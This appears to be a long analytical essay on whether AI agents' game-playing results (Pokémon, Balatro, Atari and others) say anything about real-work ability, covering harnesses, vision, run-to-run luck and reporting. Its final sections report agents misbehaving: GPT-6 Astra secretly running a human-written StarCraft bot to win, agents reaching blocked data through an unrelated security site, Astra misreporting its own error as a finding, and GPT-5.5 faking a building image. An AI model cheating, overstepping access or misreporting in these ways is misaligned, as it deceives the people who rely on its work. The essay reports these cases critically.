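Defenders of game results point out that models also use a harness in real work, and scores on work-like tests depend on it too. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models improve their own harnesses on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and AppWorld (operating simulated apps). Each model started with a minimal harness, looked for patterns in its failures, proposed small changes to the harness and kept only those that passed a further round of tests.

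The pass rate rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 132% in relative terms, which would take a pass rate of 20% to about 46%. Gains this large are easier to achieve when starting from a minimal harness than from one that engineers have improved for months. Still, they show that separating the model's contribution from the harness's is a problem outside games too.

*Self-Harness* also includes a check that most game projects lack. Zhang and colleagues held out some tasks while the model revised its harness, and pass rates rose on those tasks too, so the revisions had captured something more general than the answers to particular tasks. A developer who adjusts a harness to Pokémon Red and reports a win in Pokémon Red has no held-out tasks for making this check.

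Whether a game result with a harness is a fair guide to work depends on what the harness supplied. Many offices could provide a place for notes, a critic or a summary of past work, but few could provide a guidebook that names the next destination. A company's database can also give the agent exact figures that it would otherwise have to read off a screen, as a harness does when it supplies the game state.

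The employer also has to be willing to adjust the harness. Several hundred revisions may be worthwhile for an agent that will process the same kind of invoice every day for years, especially if another model makes the revisions. But a one-time project may be over before the harness is ready.

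## Does poor vision hide good planning?

Many models read the screen badly, and a harness that supplies the game state as text removes the need to read it. Without that text, a model may choose a sensible route to a staircase but walk into a wall, and its score will show only that it didn't reach the staircase. If poor vision caused the failure, the score understates how well the model plans.

### How one misread tile spoils a plan

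In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, used one model to plan and another to carry out the plan. In one example, the correct moves were to push right and then up. The acting model misread a box's position as one column too far to the right, so it pushed right twice and lost the level. Anyone who saw only the moves would take this for bad planning.

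Pokémon is more forgiving, since walking into a wall costs only a step. A misreading does more damage there when it gets into the agent's notes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, study an agent that plays Pac-Man and describe each step with three functions. Slightly simplified, they are:

*zₜ* = *V*(*oₜ*)

*mₜ* = *U*(*mₜ₋₁*, *zₜ*, *eₜ*)

*aₜ* = *π*(*oₜ*, *mₜ*)

The agent interprets the picture *oₜ* as a set of facts *zₜ*, such as where the walls and ghosts are. It combines these facts with its old memory *mₜ₋₁* and the feedback *eₜ* from its last move to form a new memory *mₜ*, then picks an action *aₜ*. Because each memory builds on the one before, a misreading at step 50 can still affect the action at step 5,000. An agent that once recorded a wall where there was a gap will keep planning detours that would make sense if the wall were there.

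Even a model that reads screens fairly accurately will often make such mistakes. One of the Pac-Man maps in this study has 525 cells, in a grid of 25 by 21. If a model read each cell correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole map right on only 59% of screens. Wang and colleagues trained the vision of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to copy maps from screenshots. The best version got every cell right in 427 of 531 screenshots. Many of the remaining errors would do no harm in play, but leaving out a wall on the planned route would.

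Misreading a scene can also make a model look stubborn. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol instructions that it couldn't carry out from where it stood, and checked whether it handed the problem back to the planner. It did so 0.4% of the time, but 94.5% of the time when they added relevant facts about the scene from Claude Opus 5. Random facts in the same format didn't help, so the format can't explain the improvement.

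Without the added facts, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed unable to give up a hopeless plan. But the facts also indicated which parts of the scene were relevant, so some of the gain may come from knowing what to look at rather than from overcoming poor vision.

### Four days outside a gym

Claude Opus 4.5 had this kind of trouble on Anthropic's public stream. To reach the gym in Celadon City, the player has to remove a small tree with a technique called Cut. Claude walked around the building for about four days (some 8,000 steps), looking for a way in. It tried to walk through walls. It knew that Cut had something to do with getting in, but tried to use it on the gym's roof.

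Eventually Claude left to clear the villains' hideout and run other errands. It came back more than 13,000 steps later and found the tree almost at once.

The attempt on the roof makes it unlikely that Claude had forgotten about Cut. Its later success shows that it could recognise the tree at least some of the time. A viewer who followed the stream closely described Claude walking past the tree while searching for an open path, then spotting it minutes later on the way back, when it had stopped searching. The viewer compared this to the experiment in which people watching a basketball game fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

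On this account, Claude's plan affected what it saw, and it missed a tree because it was looking for a gap. The same viewer noticed something similar in the hideout, where arrow tiles on the floor send the character sliding. Claude usually told these tiles apart from the green boxes nearby, but confused them when it was close to its goal. It also mistook a grey wall for the elevator after hours of searching. Better vision might not prevent errors that depend on what the model expects to find.

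The record of what happened at the gym contains only the screenshots, Claude's written reasoning and its button presses, so it can't show why Claude walked past the tree. When the reasoning doesn't mention the tree, Claude may have missed it in the image, or it may have seen the tree and ignored it. An emulator can save and restore any moment of a game, so a tester could return to the spot beside the tree and run several attempts. In half of them, the harness would add a line of text saying that a small tree stands between the character and the gym. If Claude then cut the tree, it had previously failed to notice the tree, but if it still walked past, it had failed to realize it should use Cut.

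People who used Opus 4.5 for programming struggled to reconcile its gameplay with its coding. One of them wrote that the model could produce a thousand lines of good code in a day, and suspected that vision explained much of the difference. The model receives code as text, and in this person's set-up the notes were also text files.

But this programmer also read those files and made small corrections before Claude continued. On the stream, nobody told Claude that what looked like a rug was the elevator. Developers have also trained models heavily on programming. Because of these differences, the contrast can't show how much of the trouble was due to vision. It does suggest that Claude's four days outside a gym are too pessimistic a guide to a job in which a colleague can point out what it has missed.

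### 500 short tasks in ten games

It's easier to see why an agent failed when the task takes a minute and needs little long-term planning. Ashok and colleagues, who wrote the quiz about fan-made Pokémon games, also built GameBoyWorlds-Execution, which has 50 such tasks in each of ten Game Boy games. The games come from five series: Pokémon, Zelda, Bomberman, the detective game Deja Vu, and Sword of Hope, a fantasy game played almost entirely through menus.

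Each task starts from a saved moment in a game and gives the agent 75 steps, with one button press per step. The agent sees a small greyscale picture and has no access to the game's internal state. It might have to use a potion on a Pokémon, talk to a farmer, or destroy an enemy with a bomb and get out of the way. The researchers completed every task from the same starting point, so all of them are possible.

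The best of the five models tested, Gemini-3.6-Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks. The others included GPT-5-Mini and Claude-4.5-Haiku. These are cheaper models, and their makers' strongest models might have done better.

The models were fairly good at menus but did badly at some of the simplest tasks, in which the character has to walk up to a person or object and interact with it. Poor vision would produce this pattern, because a menu has a few entries in fixed places, while talking to someone requires the character to stand on exactly the right tile and face the right way. But menus also take fewer moves and need no route, so a model with perfect vision might do better at menus too.

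Deja Vu was the hardest game, and no model completed more than 22% of its tasks. The player points at objects in a still picture, so walking can't be the problem, but pointing accurately may be. The game also has unusual rules, though. For example, a player has to select an eye icon before clicking on an item to inspect it, and an agent that doesn't know this will fail however well it sees.

The researchers had Claude Code label Gemini-3.6-Flash's failures by cause and checked a subset of the labels by hand. Imprecise perception, poor alignment on the screen and badly timed interactions came up consistently. The agent also repeated the same actions and didn't know some of the games' rules, and the part that planned was poorly coordinated with the part that pressed the buttons.

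These labels show where the attempts went wrong more reliably than why. If a character stops one tile short of the farmer, the model may have misread the distance, or read it correctly and pressed the button too few times. Claude Code had to guess the cause from the record, as viewers did at the gym, and may have misread some screens itself.

### The same game as pixels and as text

A better way to separate the causes is to have the same model play the same game from screenshots alone, from text alone, and from both. Failures that disappear when the model gets text were due to vision, and the rest have some other cause. Giving the model both shows whether screenshots help, or even mislead, a model that already has the text.

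The text must contain only what a player could see on the screen. A minimap like the one on the Gemini stream would be unsuitable if it showed areas off the screen, because the model would have more information as well as a more convenient format.

*Orak* (2025) compared how models played from screenshots and from text, excluding games in which the text contained extra information. Every model ranked substantially lower with screenshots alone. Giving models both had mixed effects. Claude benefited from the added screenshots in Street Fighter III, a fighting game whose visual details are hard to put into words.

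Newer studies also find that text is easier for models. *VisGym* (2026) reports that models did better with text than with images of the same information in every task it compared except a puzzle about matchstick equations. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on four visual tasks, including Minesweeper, with and without a written description of each image. The descriptions helped in all four. On a longest-path puzzle, the model that saw only images learned very little, while the one that also had descriptions quickly approached a perfect score.

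Li and colleagues tested stronger models on Sokoban and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions. They asked the planner and the actor to report the same facts about the same scene. If the reports disagree, at least one is wrong. The table shows how often the reports disagreed when the same model played both roles.

| Model | Screenshots | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.5% | 9.6% |
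| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.6% | 2.5% |

Vision accounts for nearly all of the disagreements between two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and about two thirds of those between two copies of Opus 5. The two copies of Opus 5 still gave different accounts of a written description almost one time in ten. The true error rates may be higher than the disagreement rates, because two copies of a model can make the same mistake and agree.

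The researchers also gave the agents the true facts about each scene. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as actor, this raised the success rate from 47.2% to 84.1%, eliminating about 70% of the failures. In these short puzzles, then, bad information about the scene hid a lot of good planning, though the pair still failed on about 16% of attempts.

Li and colleagues also report that the planner and actor disagreed at least once in 85% of the failed attempts they analysed. This is weaker evidence that disagreement causes failure than the experiment with true facts. If two copies of Opus 5 disagree at 26.5% of handovers, and the handovers are independent, 95% of attempts with ten handovers would include at least one disagreement, and many of those attempts would be successful.

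Two other studies removed the need for vision and still found poor play. In *TextAtari*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) turned 23 Atari games into text by reading objects' positions from each game's memory. The benchmark allows games of up to 100,000 steps, but to save money they stopped at 1,000, a little over three minutes of play at five steps a second. The three models they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama3.1-8B, did far worse than human players.

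These models were small even for 2025. They also didn't play the same games from screenshots, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done that way. Text can also make a game harder in some ways. A person sees at a glance that a ball is heading for the left side of the screen, while a model that gets a list of coordinates has to work that out from the numbers.

The more recent Pac-Man study by Wang and colleagues has a clearer result. They gave Qwen3.5-9B the maze as text, along with the positions of everything in it and the directions in which it could move. The model cleared none of 96 games. Poor vision can't explain this, because the model received no images. A small model can evidently lack the skill to play even when it has perfect information. After long training on text mazes, the best version cleared 78 of 96 games on mazes it hadn't trained on. Two other versions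 from this training were tested on mazes with a different size and layout and more pellets, and each cleared none of 96 games.

None of these experiments covers a game as long as Pokémon, so they can't show what share of the failures in a long run comes from vision. Other problems remain in longer runs with text. The programming harnesses in the PokéAgent Challenge lost track of their progress even though they could read the game state, and the Claude models that misplayed the Necrobinder received everything as text. A clearer view of Mt. Moon might not have corrected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's false belief about where it would wake up.

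*VisGym* hints at why long runs are harder. When its agents received more of their own history, they repeated their last action less often but still had trouble tracking what had changed. An accurate text description of the current screen won't correct an agent's errors about what it did earlier.

### How far vision has improved

In May 2025, models could hardly play video games from raw screenshots. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten games from the 1990s, including three whose names were kept secret. The models received only the screen, the controls and the goal of the game, and could keep notes. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48% of the benchmark.

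That score comes from a single checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, which both models reached 4.8% of the way through the game. Neither reached a checkpoint in the other nine games. The best score rose to 1.6% in a three-game version that paused while the model was thinking, but this was the same 4.8% averaged over three games instead of ten. When the researchers looked more closely, they did find that pausing helped.

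Some of the failures were clearly visual. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash spent all its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead. Others weren't, such as when GPT-4o, playing the same game, overwrote its notes about where it had been and then went back and forth between the same areas.

A failure in a Zelda game is harder to classify. Every model noticed that the exit from the first room was at the bottom of the screen, but kept pressing "down" regardless of where the character stood. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing. The models may also have misjudged the character's position relative to the door, which would make the failure partly one of vision.

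Three simple practice games help show which skills the models lacked. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both clicked on all ten targets. In another, Claude completed eight of ten mazes and Gemini five. In the third, which required dragging a marker along a path, Claude completed one of ten levels and Gemini none. Following a path with the mouse was now the main difficulty for these two models, rather than finding a target on the screen.

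Vision has improved a lot since then. By late 2025, according to the viewer who described the gym episode, Opus 4.5 had no trouble finding doors and recognised the important buildings as soon as they appeared. Claude Fable 5 won Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, which contradicts Ashok and colleagues' conclusion that even the leading models can't play through such a game without harnesses that help them perceive it. That conclusion may still hold for the cheaper models they tested.

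Fable 5's memory of the game may have made up for some weakness in its vision. A model needs less visual evidence to find a door if the door's location is already in its memory. So success in a famous game doesn't show that the vision problem is solved.

Recent models still struggle with moving images. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and others on 20 Atari games, with ten 30-second runs per game. The game paused while the model was thinking, so slow replies didn't lower its score. The models often misjudged which way an object was moving. In Assault, an enemy's shot can hit the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears, which leaves only a few frames to see where it's going.

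For 16 games, Fu and colleagues compared language models with a neural network trained on that particular game. The trained network took first place in 14 of them. Unlike the language models, it had practised the game, so the gap reflects practice as well as vision.

Text sometimes helped the models in these games and sometimes misled them. After a miss in Breakout, the screen may show no ball until the player presses a button to serve a new one. A model that doesn't realise this will wait forever, but a short message saying it has lost a life can get it to resume playing. However, models, especially weaker ones, also followed old text in their history when it conflicted with the latest picture. Fu and colleagues also saw models repeat sequences of actions when given the full history of the run. A harness that adds more text can therefore make an agent rely less on what is on the screen.

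The best models seem to have much less trouble with still screens that show clear options. GPT-6 Astra rarely loses at SpireClimb's base difficulty, even though it has to click the right things on a screen. This fits Ashok and colleagues' finding that weaker models were strong in menus. Poor vision should therefore hide less of a current model's planning ability in games with little movement, such as Slay the Spire, than in games that depend on precise positions or fast motion.

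### Work that depends on reading a screen

People who trust game results can reply that many jobs also require accurate vision. An agent may have to find a button in an old accounting program, read a value from a chart or drag a file into the right folder. Even with a good plan, it could pay the wrong supplier because it read a figure from the wrong row of a spreadsheet. For such work, a test should measure vision too, and a score lowered by poor vision doesn't understate how useful the agent would be.

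Programming can depend on vision too. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) had models write programs that play games, and those programs had to find the objects on the screen. Finding them was a bottleneck when the models had to rely on their own perception instead of perfect information. When GPT-5.6 Luna did not look at the game before writing the program, its average score over 16 games fell from 0.685 to 0.395. A programmer who builds a website faces a similar problem when the code runs but the page looks wrong.

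The games make different demands on vision from most office work. Office software labels its buttons with words and rarely requires the user to track fast-moving objects. A model that can't follow a shot across an Atari screen may still be able to fill in a form, so its Atari score would understate how well it could do that job. A game score can also overstate ability if the agent received the game state as text. An agent that did well at Slay the Spire this way may have poor vision that the game didn't test, and so may do worse in an office program that it can only see.

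A game played from text is the fairer comparison for work that arrives as text, such as most programming and much legal and customer correspondence. Epoch AI's EBR-bench goes further by using a board game that requires no spatial reasoning.

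## What can a single run show?

During its first attempt at Pokémon Blue, Gemini failed the Safari Zone because its bag happened to be full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. Perfect vision would not have prevented this. Claude Opus 4.7 had better luck. When earlier Claude models got stuck, they often used Dig, a technique for leaving a cave instantly, which reset the puzzles they had partly solved. None of Opus 4.7's creatures could learn Dig, so it later threw away the item that teaches it.

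This kind of luck can make a single run overstate or understate an agent's ability. The famous runs are more likely to overstate it, because people restart runs that stall and announce the ones that succeed.

### Why most playthroughs happen only once

One attempt at Pokémon took several weeks in 2025. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimates that a rigorous test would need at least ten attempts, which might take a year, and by then there would be new models to test.

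Running the attempts side by side would save time but not money. In the Hacker News thread *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, a commenter multiplied the 1.88 billion tokens of one run by the price of output tokens and got $22,560. This is probably too high, since most of an agent's tokens are input, which costs less. But even if a run cost a quarter of that, ten runs would cost about $56,000.

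Shorter games are much cheaper to run. In *DemoEvolve* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each run of Balatro, a roguelike in which the player scores points with poker hands, cost about $2.13. Because of this lower cost, most repeated tests use games like Balatro and Slay the Spire, or only the opening of a Pokémon game, as the PokéAgent Challenge did.

### One win, ten games and fifteen games

An agent's success rate is the share of runs it would win if it played repeatedly under the same conditions. A 95% interval gives the range of success rates that fit the results reasonably well. The exact method excludes a rate if it would produce a result at least this good, or at least this bad, less than 2.5% of the time.

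If an agent wins its only run, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, so it may fail almost every time or never. The lower limit is 2.5% because an agent with a lower success rate would have less than a 2.5% chance of winning that run. The win doesn't rule out any higher rate.

If an agent wins all *n* of its runs, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is the value of *p* for which *pⁿ* = 0.025. With ten wins in ten runs, the lower end is 69%. Getting it above 90% takes 36 wins in 36 runs.

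Single runs are even less useful for ranking models. If two models each win half their runs, comparing one run of each will show one winning and the other losing half the time. A commenter in the thread about Pokémon Crystal thought Gemini 3 Pro was better than 2.5 Pro, but objected that a single run from each was "not strong evidence".

Ten games per agent help less than one might expect. Cheng and colleagues calculated a p-value of 37% for their gap between three wins in ten and six in ten. This means that if you wrote the nine wins and eleven losses on 20 cards, shuffled them and dealt ten to each set-up, one of the set-ups would get three wins or fewer in 37% of deals. This share is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want it below 5%. A high p-value doesn't show that the set-ups are equally good. If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, the researchers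 would need between 40 and 50 games with each set-up to have an 80% chance of a p-value below 5%.

BalatroBench ranks language models by the average round they reach in Balatro. In February 2026, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had won nine of its 15 runs. Another commenter pointed out that the runs were at the lowest difficulty and that the harness included a strategy guide. If the runs are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for Gemini's win rate in this setup is about 32% to 84%.

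One of the six losses was due to a bug that occurred when Gemini tried to sell a card, a legal move. According to Summarizer's *Balatro Gaming Benchmark*, which collects comments from the thread, a reader asked the benchmark's creator to exclude every run with the affected seed. That would be fair if the same rule applied to all models, but excluding only some losses would inflate the score.

### Repeated seeds

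A seed is the starting value from which a game generates its random events, such as which cards a shop sells. Che and colleagues played each of BalatroBench's five fixed seeds three times in their final tests. The 15 runs by Gemini 3 Pro were probably also three runs on each of five seeds.

Runs on the same seed aren't fully independent. If a seed offers a powerful card early, the agent is more likely to win all three. A standard formula estimates how many independent runs would be as informative as *n* runs in groups of *m*:

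*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if runs on the same seed are no more alike than runs on different seeds, and 1 if the seed determines the result. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that developers report this correlation for their tests. Gemini's 15 runs would be equivalent to seven or eight independent runs if *ρ* were 0.5, but only five if it were 1. With *ρ* at 1, three winning seeds out of five would give an interval of 15% to 95%.

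*Orak* used a single seed for all its runs of Slay the Spire, so its scores measure the models' performance on only one randomly generated version of the game. But using the same seeds for two agents makes the comparison fairer, because neither gets an easier set of games. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) compared two sets of trained neural networks on the same 512 seeds for each character. One set won 208 games and the other won 14, a difference far too large to be luck.

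Playing thousands of games doesn't correct for a difference in test conditions. The same paper cites a program called Spire Mentor, which won 14.0% of 2,500 games in its developers' tests. When the paper's researchers ran it on their own system, with somewhat different search settings, it won 8.8% of 2,000. Chance would almost never produce that gap, so some difference between the set-ups must have affected the win rate.

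### Repeating the same task at work

Results on work tasks also vary from run to run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, gave several models the same expense-reimbursement task three times. Qwen scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Which of the two seemed far better would depend on whether a reader saw only the first run or only the third.

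*AgentLens* (2026) repeated a full programming test five times with the same model. Of the 32 combinations of task and simulated user, the agent always passed 15, always failed one, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found similar stability when it repeated its full test three times with two models. The standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points, and the models' ranking never changed.

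An average over many tasks is steady because good luck on one task cancels bad luck on another. A playthrough of Pokémon is a single task, so its result is more like the result on one of the 16 unsteady items in *AgentLens* than like the overall score.

Average scores also vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts by six combinations of model and harness, and found that scores from single runs of a test varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at the setting meant to make a model's choice of words as predictable as possible. The paper suggests that results on longer tasks could vary more, because early differences have more time to build up.

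### Restarted and abandoned runs

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made earlier attempts on the public stream before the run that stalled. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes the first attempt as basically a test run. The second ended after 35,000 actions because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. The third began with a new memory system. TechRadar's *I'm a massive Pokemon fan and now I'm obsessed with AI models*, written after a reset had sent Claude back to Mt. Moon, reported that Claude's best result so far was three badges. A best result tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if the agent doesn't improve.

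It can also be hard to say when a run has failed. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in Silph Co., after needing only 29,000 for everything before it, and later spent 112,000 steps in a mansion on Cinnabar Island. It got through both, though many viewers had given up hope while it was in Silph Co. A rule that ended the run after 40,000 steps at one obstacle would have recorded a failure in Silph Co. Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5 on the stream two weeks after 4.5 had entered Victory Road, so that run ended as neither a win nor a loss.

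Joel Zhang began the Gemini stream's second run on 17 May 2025 and abandoned it five days later. Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), the stream's own page, says viewers wanted Gemini to start alongside Claude 4, so the restart wasn't a way to hide a failure. But the page also says that if a limitation of the system left Gemini permanently stuck, Zhang would fix the problem and start again. Under that rule, the run that people eventually hear about is likely to be a win.

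Suppose an agent loses four runs and wins the fifth, and its developer reports only the win. The reader will calculate an interval of 2.5% to 100% for the agent's win rate. If the developer reports all five runs and says he stopped at the first win, the interval is 0.5% to 60%. If he had planned exactly five runs and the agent had won one, it would be 0.5% to 72%. The upper limits of the last two intervals differ because a good agent is less likely to lose its first four runs than to win at most one of five.

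These calculations assume that the agent stays the same, which is false if the developer repairs the harness between attempts or if the harness changes during a run, as it did in Gemini's first run. No single version of the agent played that whole game, so there is no success rate for another run to estimate.

Claude's harness changed between models. For Opus 4.7, it gained tools for zooming in on the screen and storing screenshots, and Claude could queue more button presses. Readers of *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* asked whether older models would do better with the new harness. Nobody knew, because Pokémon takes too long and costs too much to run again.

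Luck can also mislead a developer who is choosing between harnesses. In one experiment by Che and colleagues, an AI programmer revised a Balatro harness over ten rounds, testing about 20 versions on three games each. The version it selected was supposed to warn the player about a certain boss. In the final tests on the seeds used for selection, the average rose from 17.0 rounds to 19.3. But the researchers checked 517 requests to the model and found the warning in none of them. A programming error had kept it from ever appearing, so it can't have caused the improvement. On the two seeds the programmer had not seen, the average fell slightly.

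Failures also attract less publicity. When Gemini finished Pokémon Blue, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai joined in the publicity, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master*. *On Getting Unstuck*, an essay about the version of Claude that won, mentions that several other versions never got past Mt. Moon.

### What one long run can still show

A single win still shows that an agent can win, even if it came after 20 unreported failures. A player pressing buttons at random would not finish Pokémon Red in any realistic time, so an agent that finishes must be playing better than chance. Gemini has also beaten Pokémon with progressively weaker harnesses, including one comparable to Claude's. Those wins can't be combined into one success rate, but they make it very unlikely that the first was a fluke.

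Luck evens out over a long game only if no single obstacle dominates the step count. In Opus 4.5's run, Silph Co. and the mansion took more than four times as many steps as the Safari Zone and everything before Silph Co. combined. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of getting past an obstacle at every step and needs 50,000 steps on average. Nine times out of ten, it will need between 2,600 and 150,000 steps. The total for one run may therefore depend mostly on luck in one or two places.

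A long run also contains thousands of decisions, which can reveal an agent's habits. In the Hacker News thread *Watch LLMs play 21,000 hands of Poker*, a commenter worried that 160 games were too few. After learning that a game with the larger models cost about $30, the commenter accepted that the games, with more than a thousand decisions in total, would still show some trends.

This is a good way to find habits, but the decisions within a run are correlated. A single false belief about items affected weeks of Opus 4.5's choices in Silph Co., and the model might not have formed that belief in a fresh run. By the same formula as for seeds, 10,000 decisions from one run with a correlation of 0.1 give about as much information as ten independent ones. The trouble with Dig is better evidence of a habit, because viewers saw it in separate runs by several Claude models.

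### What to report

A result that others can use to rank agents or forecast their performance should come with the following:

- **The number of runs**, and how many different seeds they used.
- **The stopping rule**, chosen before the first run. Cheng and colleagues decided in advance to count the first ten completed games in each set-up. Entropic Thoughts' *Updated LLM Benchmark (Gemini 3 Flash)* gave each model a fixed budget of $0.15 to show how far it could get in nine text adventures.
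- **A fixed harness**, described in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. If the developer changes it, the count starts again.
- **Actions and cost**, with button presses listed separately from steps.
- **All failures**, including crashes, restarts and runs that the developer dropped for a newer model, with how far each one got.
- **A human baseline under the same conditions.**

The usual human figure for Pokémon Red, 26 hours, doesn't meet the last requirement. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* doubted that it represents an average person, even excluding people who gave up. At eight or nine, the commenter couldn't get out of the first room, which requires standing on the carpet and pressing down. The post's author replied that 26 hours was about right for his childhood playthrough.

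How strong an agent looks at Slay the Spire 2 depends on the baseline. The game's developer reports that people win 16% of their games at the lowest difficulty, while Epoch AI estimates that the best players win about 95% at the hardest. An agent that wins six out of ten games at the lowest difficulty looks very strong compared with players overall but weak compared with the best. One of Epoch AI's charts for Earthborne Rangers gives a better sense of scale by showing 30 playthroughs from each of three models alongside lines for random play and for an expert.

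In a fair human baseline, people would get the same screenshots or text as the agent, the same place to keep notes and the same limit on actions. The results would also include the people who never leave the first room.

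## Do persistence and error recovery in games carry over to long real tasks?

Even if a developer met all these conditions and found that an agent finishes Pokémon Red in 95% of its runs, an employer with a month of work to hand over would still need to know how much the job resembles the game. The game and the job both require the agent to pursue a goal over thousands of steps, keep accurate notes, notice when it believes something false, and drop a plan that isn't working. The game result overstates how well the agent will cope if the job makes one of these harder, and understates it if the job provides help that the game lacks.

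### Four demands, in the game and on the job

The goal in Pokémon never changes, and the harness can repeat it in the instructions at every step. The same is true of some programming projects. Mantell and Stewart report that in MirrorCode, Epoch AI's benchmark of long programming tasks, an AI worked on one task for 19 days without human intervention, which cost $2,600. Gemini's second run of Pokémon Blue was slightly shorter, at about 17 days. So agents can keep going for weeks outside games too, although the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, solved only 56% of the tasks.

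In many jobs the goal changes partway through because a client adds a request or a manager corrects a misunderstanding. OpenAI says that its earlier models sometimes treated such a message as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra handles these messages better. These are a company's claims about its own products, but a run of Pokémon could hardly have revealed the older models' weakness, since nobody sends the player new instructions during the game.

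Notes matter more in a game than in many jobs. On the Pokémon streams, Claude couldn't look up a fact that its notes and summaries had left out, but an office worker can search old emails. OpenAI has added an experimental feature to Codex, its programming tool, that lets Astra search earlier messages and tool outputs for a requirement or test result it didn't note. Results from a game played without such a search understate how well the agent would remember things at work.

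False beliefs are easier to notice in a game. When Claude Opus 4.5 misunderstood how to get into the gym in Celadon City, every failed attempt was a sign that something was wrong. Real work often gives no such sign. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and nothing in the task forced it to look again.

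Abandoning a failing plan is hard in both games and real work, but a job also restricts what the agent may do instead. In the StarSkirmish contest, models write programs that play the strategy game StarCraft. According to Adnkronos' *GPT-6 Astra perde a StarCraft e, per vincere, decide di barare*, Astra couldn't beat its opponents, so it downloaded Stardust, the highest-rated program written by people, and ran it instead of its own.

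In one sense this was excellent error recovery, since Astra switched from a failing approach to one more likely to win, but the new approach broke the rules. An employer would often prefer an agent that stops and reports that it can't continue. A score that counts only wins would reward the cheating, so it can overstate how useful a persistent agent would be.

Astra has also given up too easily. Tom's Hardware described a Minecraft run in which it farmed potatoes for hours instead of replacing the items it had lost. The same model can therefore persist too much in one setting and too little in another, and a single game won't show which to expect at work.

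### What games leave out

The guards in Pokémon's Saffron City tell the player that they want a drink, but real clients often don't know what they need. Surge AI, a company that sells AI training data, gives an example in *DAYJOB* (2026), its benchmark of tax work. Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit.

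But to qualify, an owner must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. Although the agent answered the question, it never mentioned that Anna would lose the tax break if her sale slipped past the end of August 2027. A vendor chose this single case to illustrate its own product, but the case shows a kind of failure that can't show up in the results of a game with fixed objectives.

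Games also limit the harm an agent can do. After Astra cheated at StarCraft, the contest's organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored its program to an earlier version. An employer can't restore a client's trust this way, or systems that belong to someone else. Adnkronos also reports that when some OpenAI agents couldn't get data from the United Nations' website, they used a Google web security training site to reach their goal. In a game, the same resourcefulness would usually harm no one.

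The quality of work may also be hard to see. A METR researcher (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build simplified versions of Slay the Spire and Balatro, with one character, one deck and no graphics, and expected it to fail. Opus used about $20 worth of tokens on Slay the Spire and $6 on Balatro, and the researcher estimated that reaching the same quality by hand would take two to eight weeks.

The researcher then played each game for about two hours. Some faults were obvious, such as a map that was very hard to read and a shop that let the player remove two cards instead of one. Others were noticeable only to someone who knew the original, such as an enemy called the Time Eater that lacked its time-eating ability. The combat still felt familiar, and the researcher could reach and beat the final boss, with some cheating to save time. The further problems in Slay the Spire were found almost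 five months later.

A knowledgeable person spent two hours checking the version of Slay the Spire that Opus programmed and still missed faults. If Opus had been playing the game instead, the result would have been clear as soon as the run ended. The researcher adds that first impressions are usually more reliable for work done by people. A manager who gives an agent's work only the quick look that is enough for a colleague's may therefore accept faulty work.

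The Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on paid freelance projects, has the same difficulty. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an architecture project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. A reviewer has to open the 3D model to see the flaws. When the organisers tried using AI judges instead of people, the judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved, although they ranked the AI models in the right order.

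When an agent earns a badge in Pokémon, both the agent and the researcher know for certain that it has succeeded.

### Practice in an obscure board game

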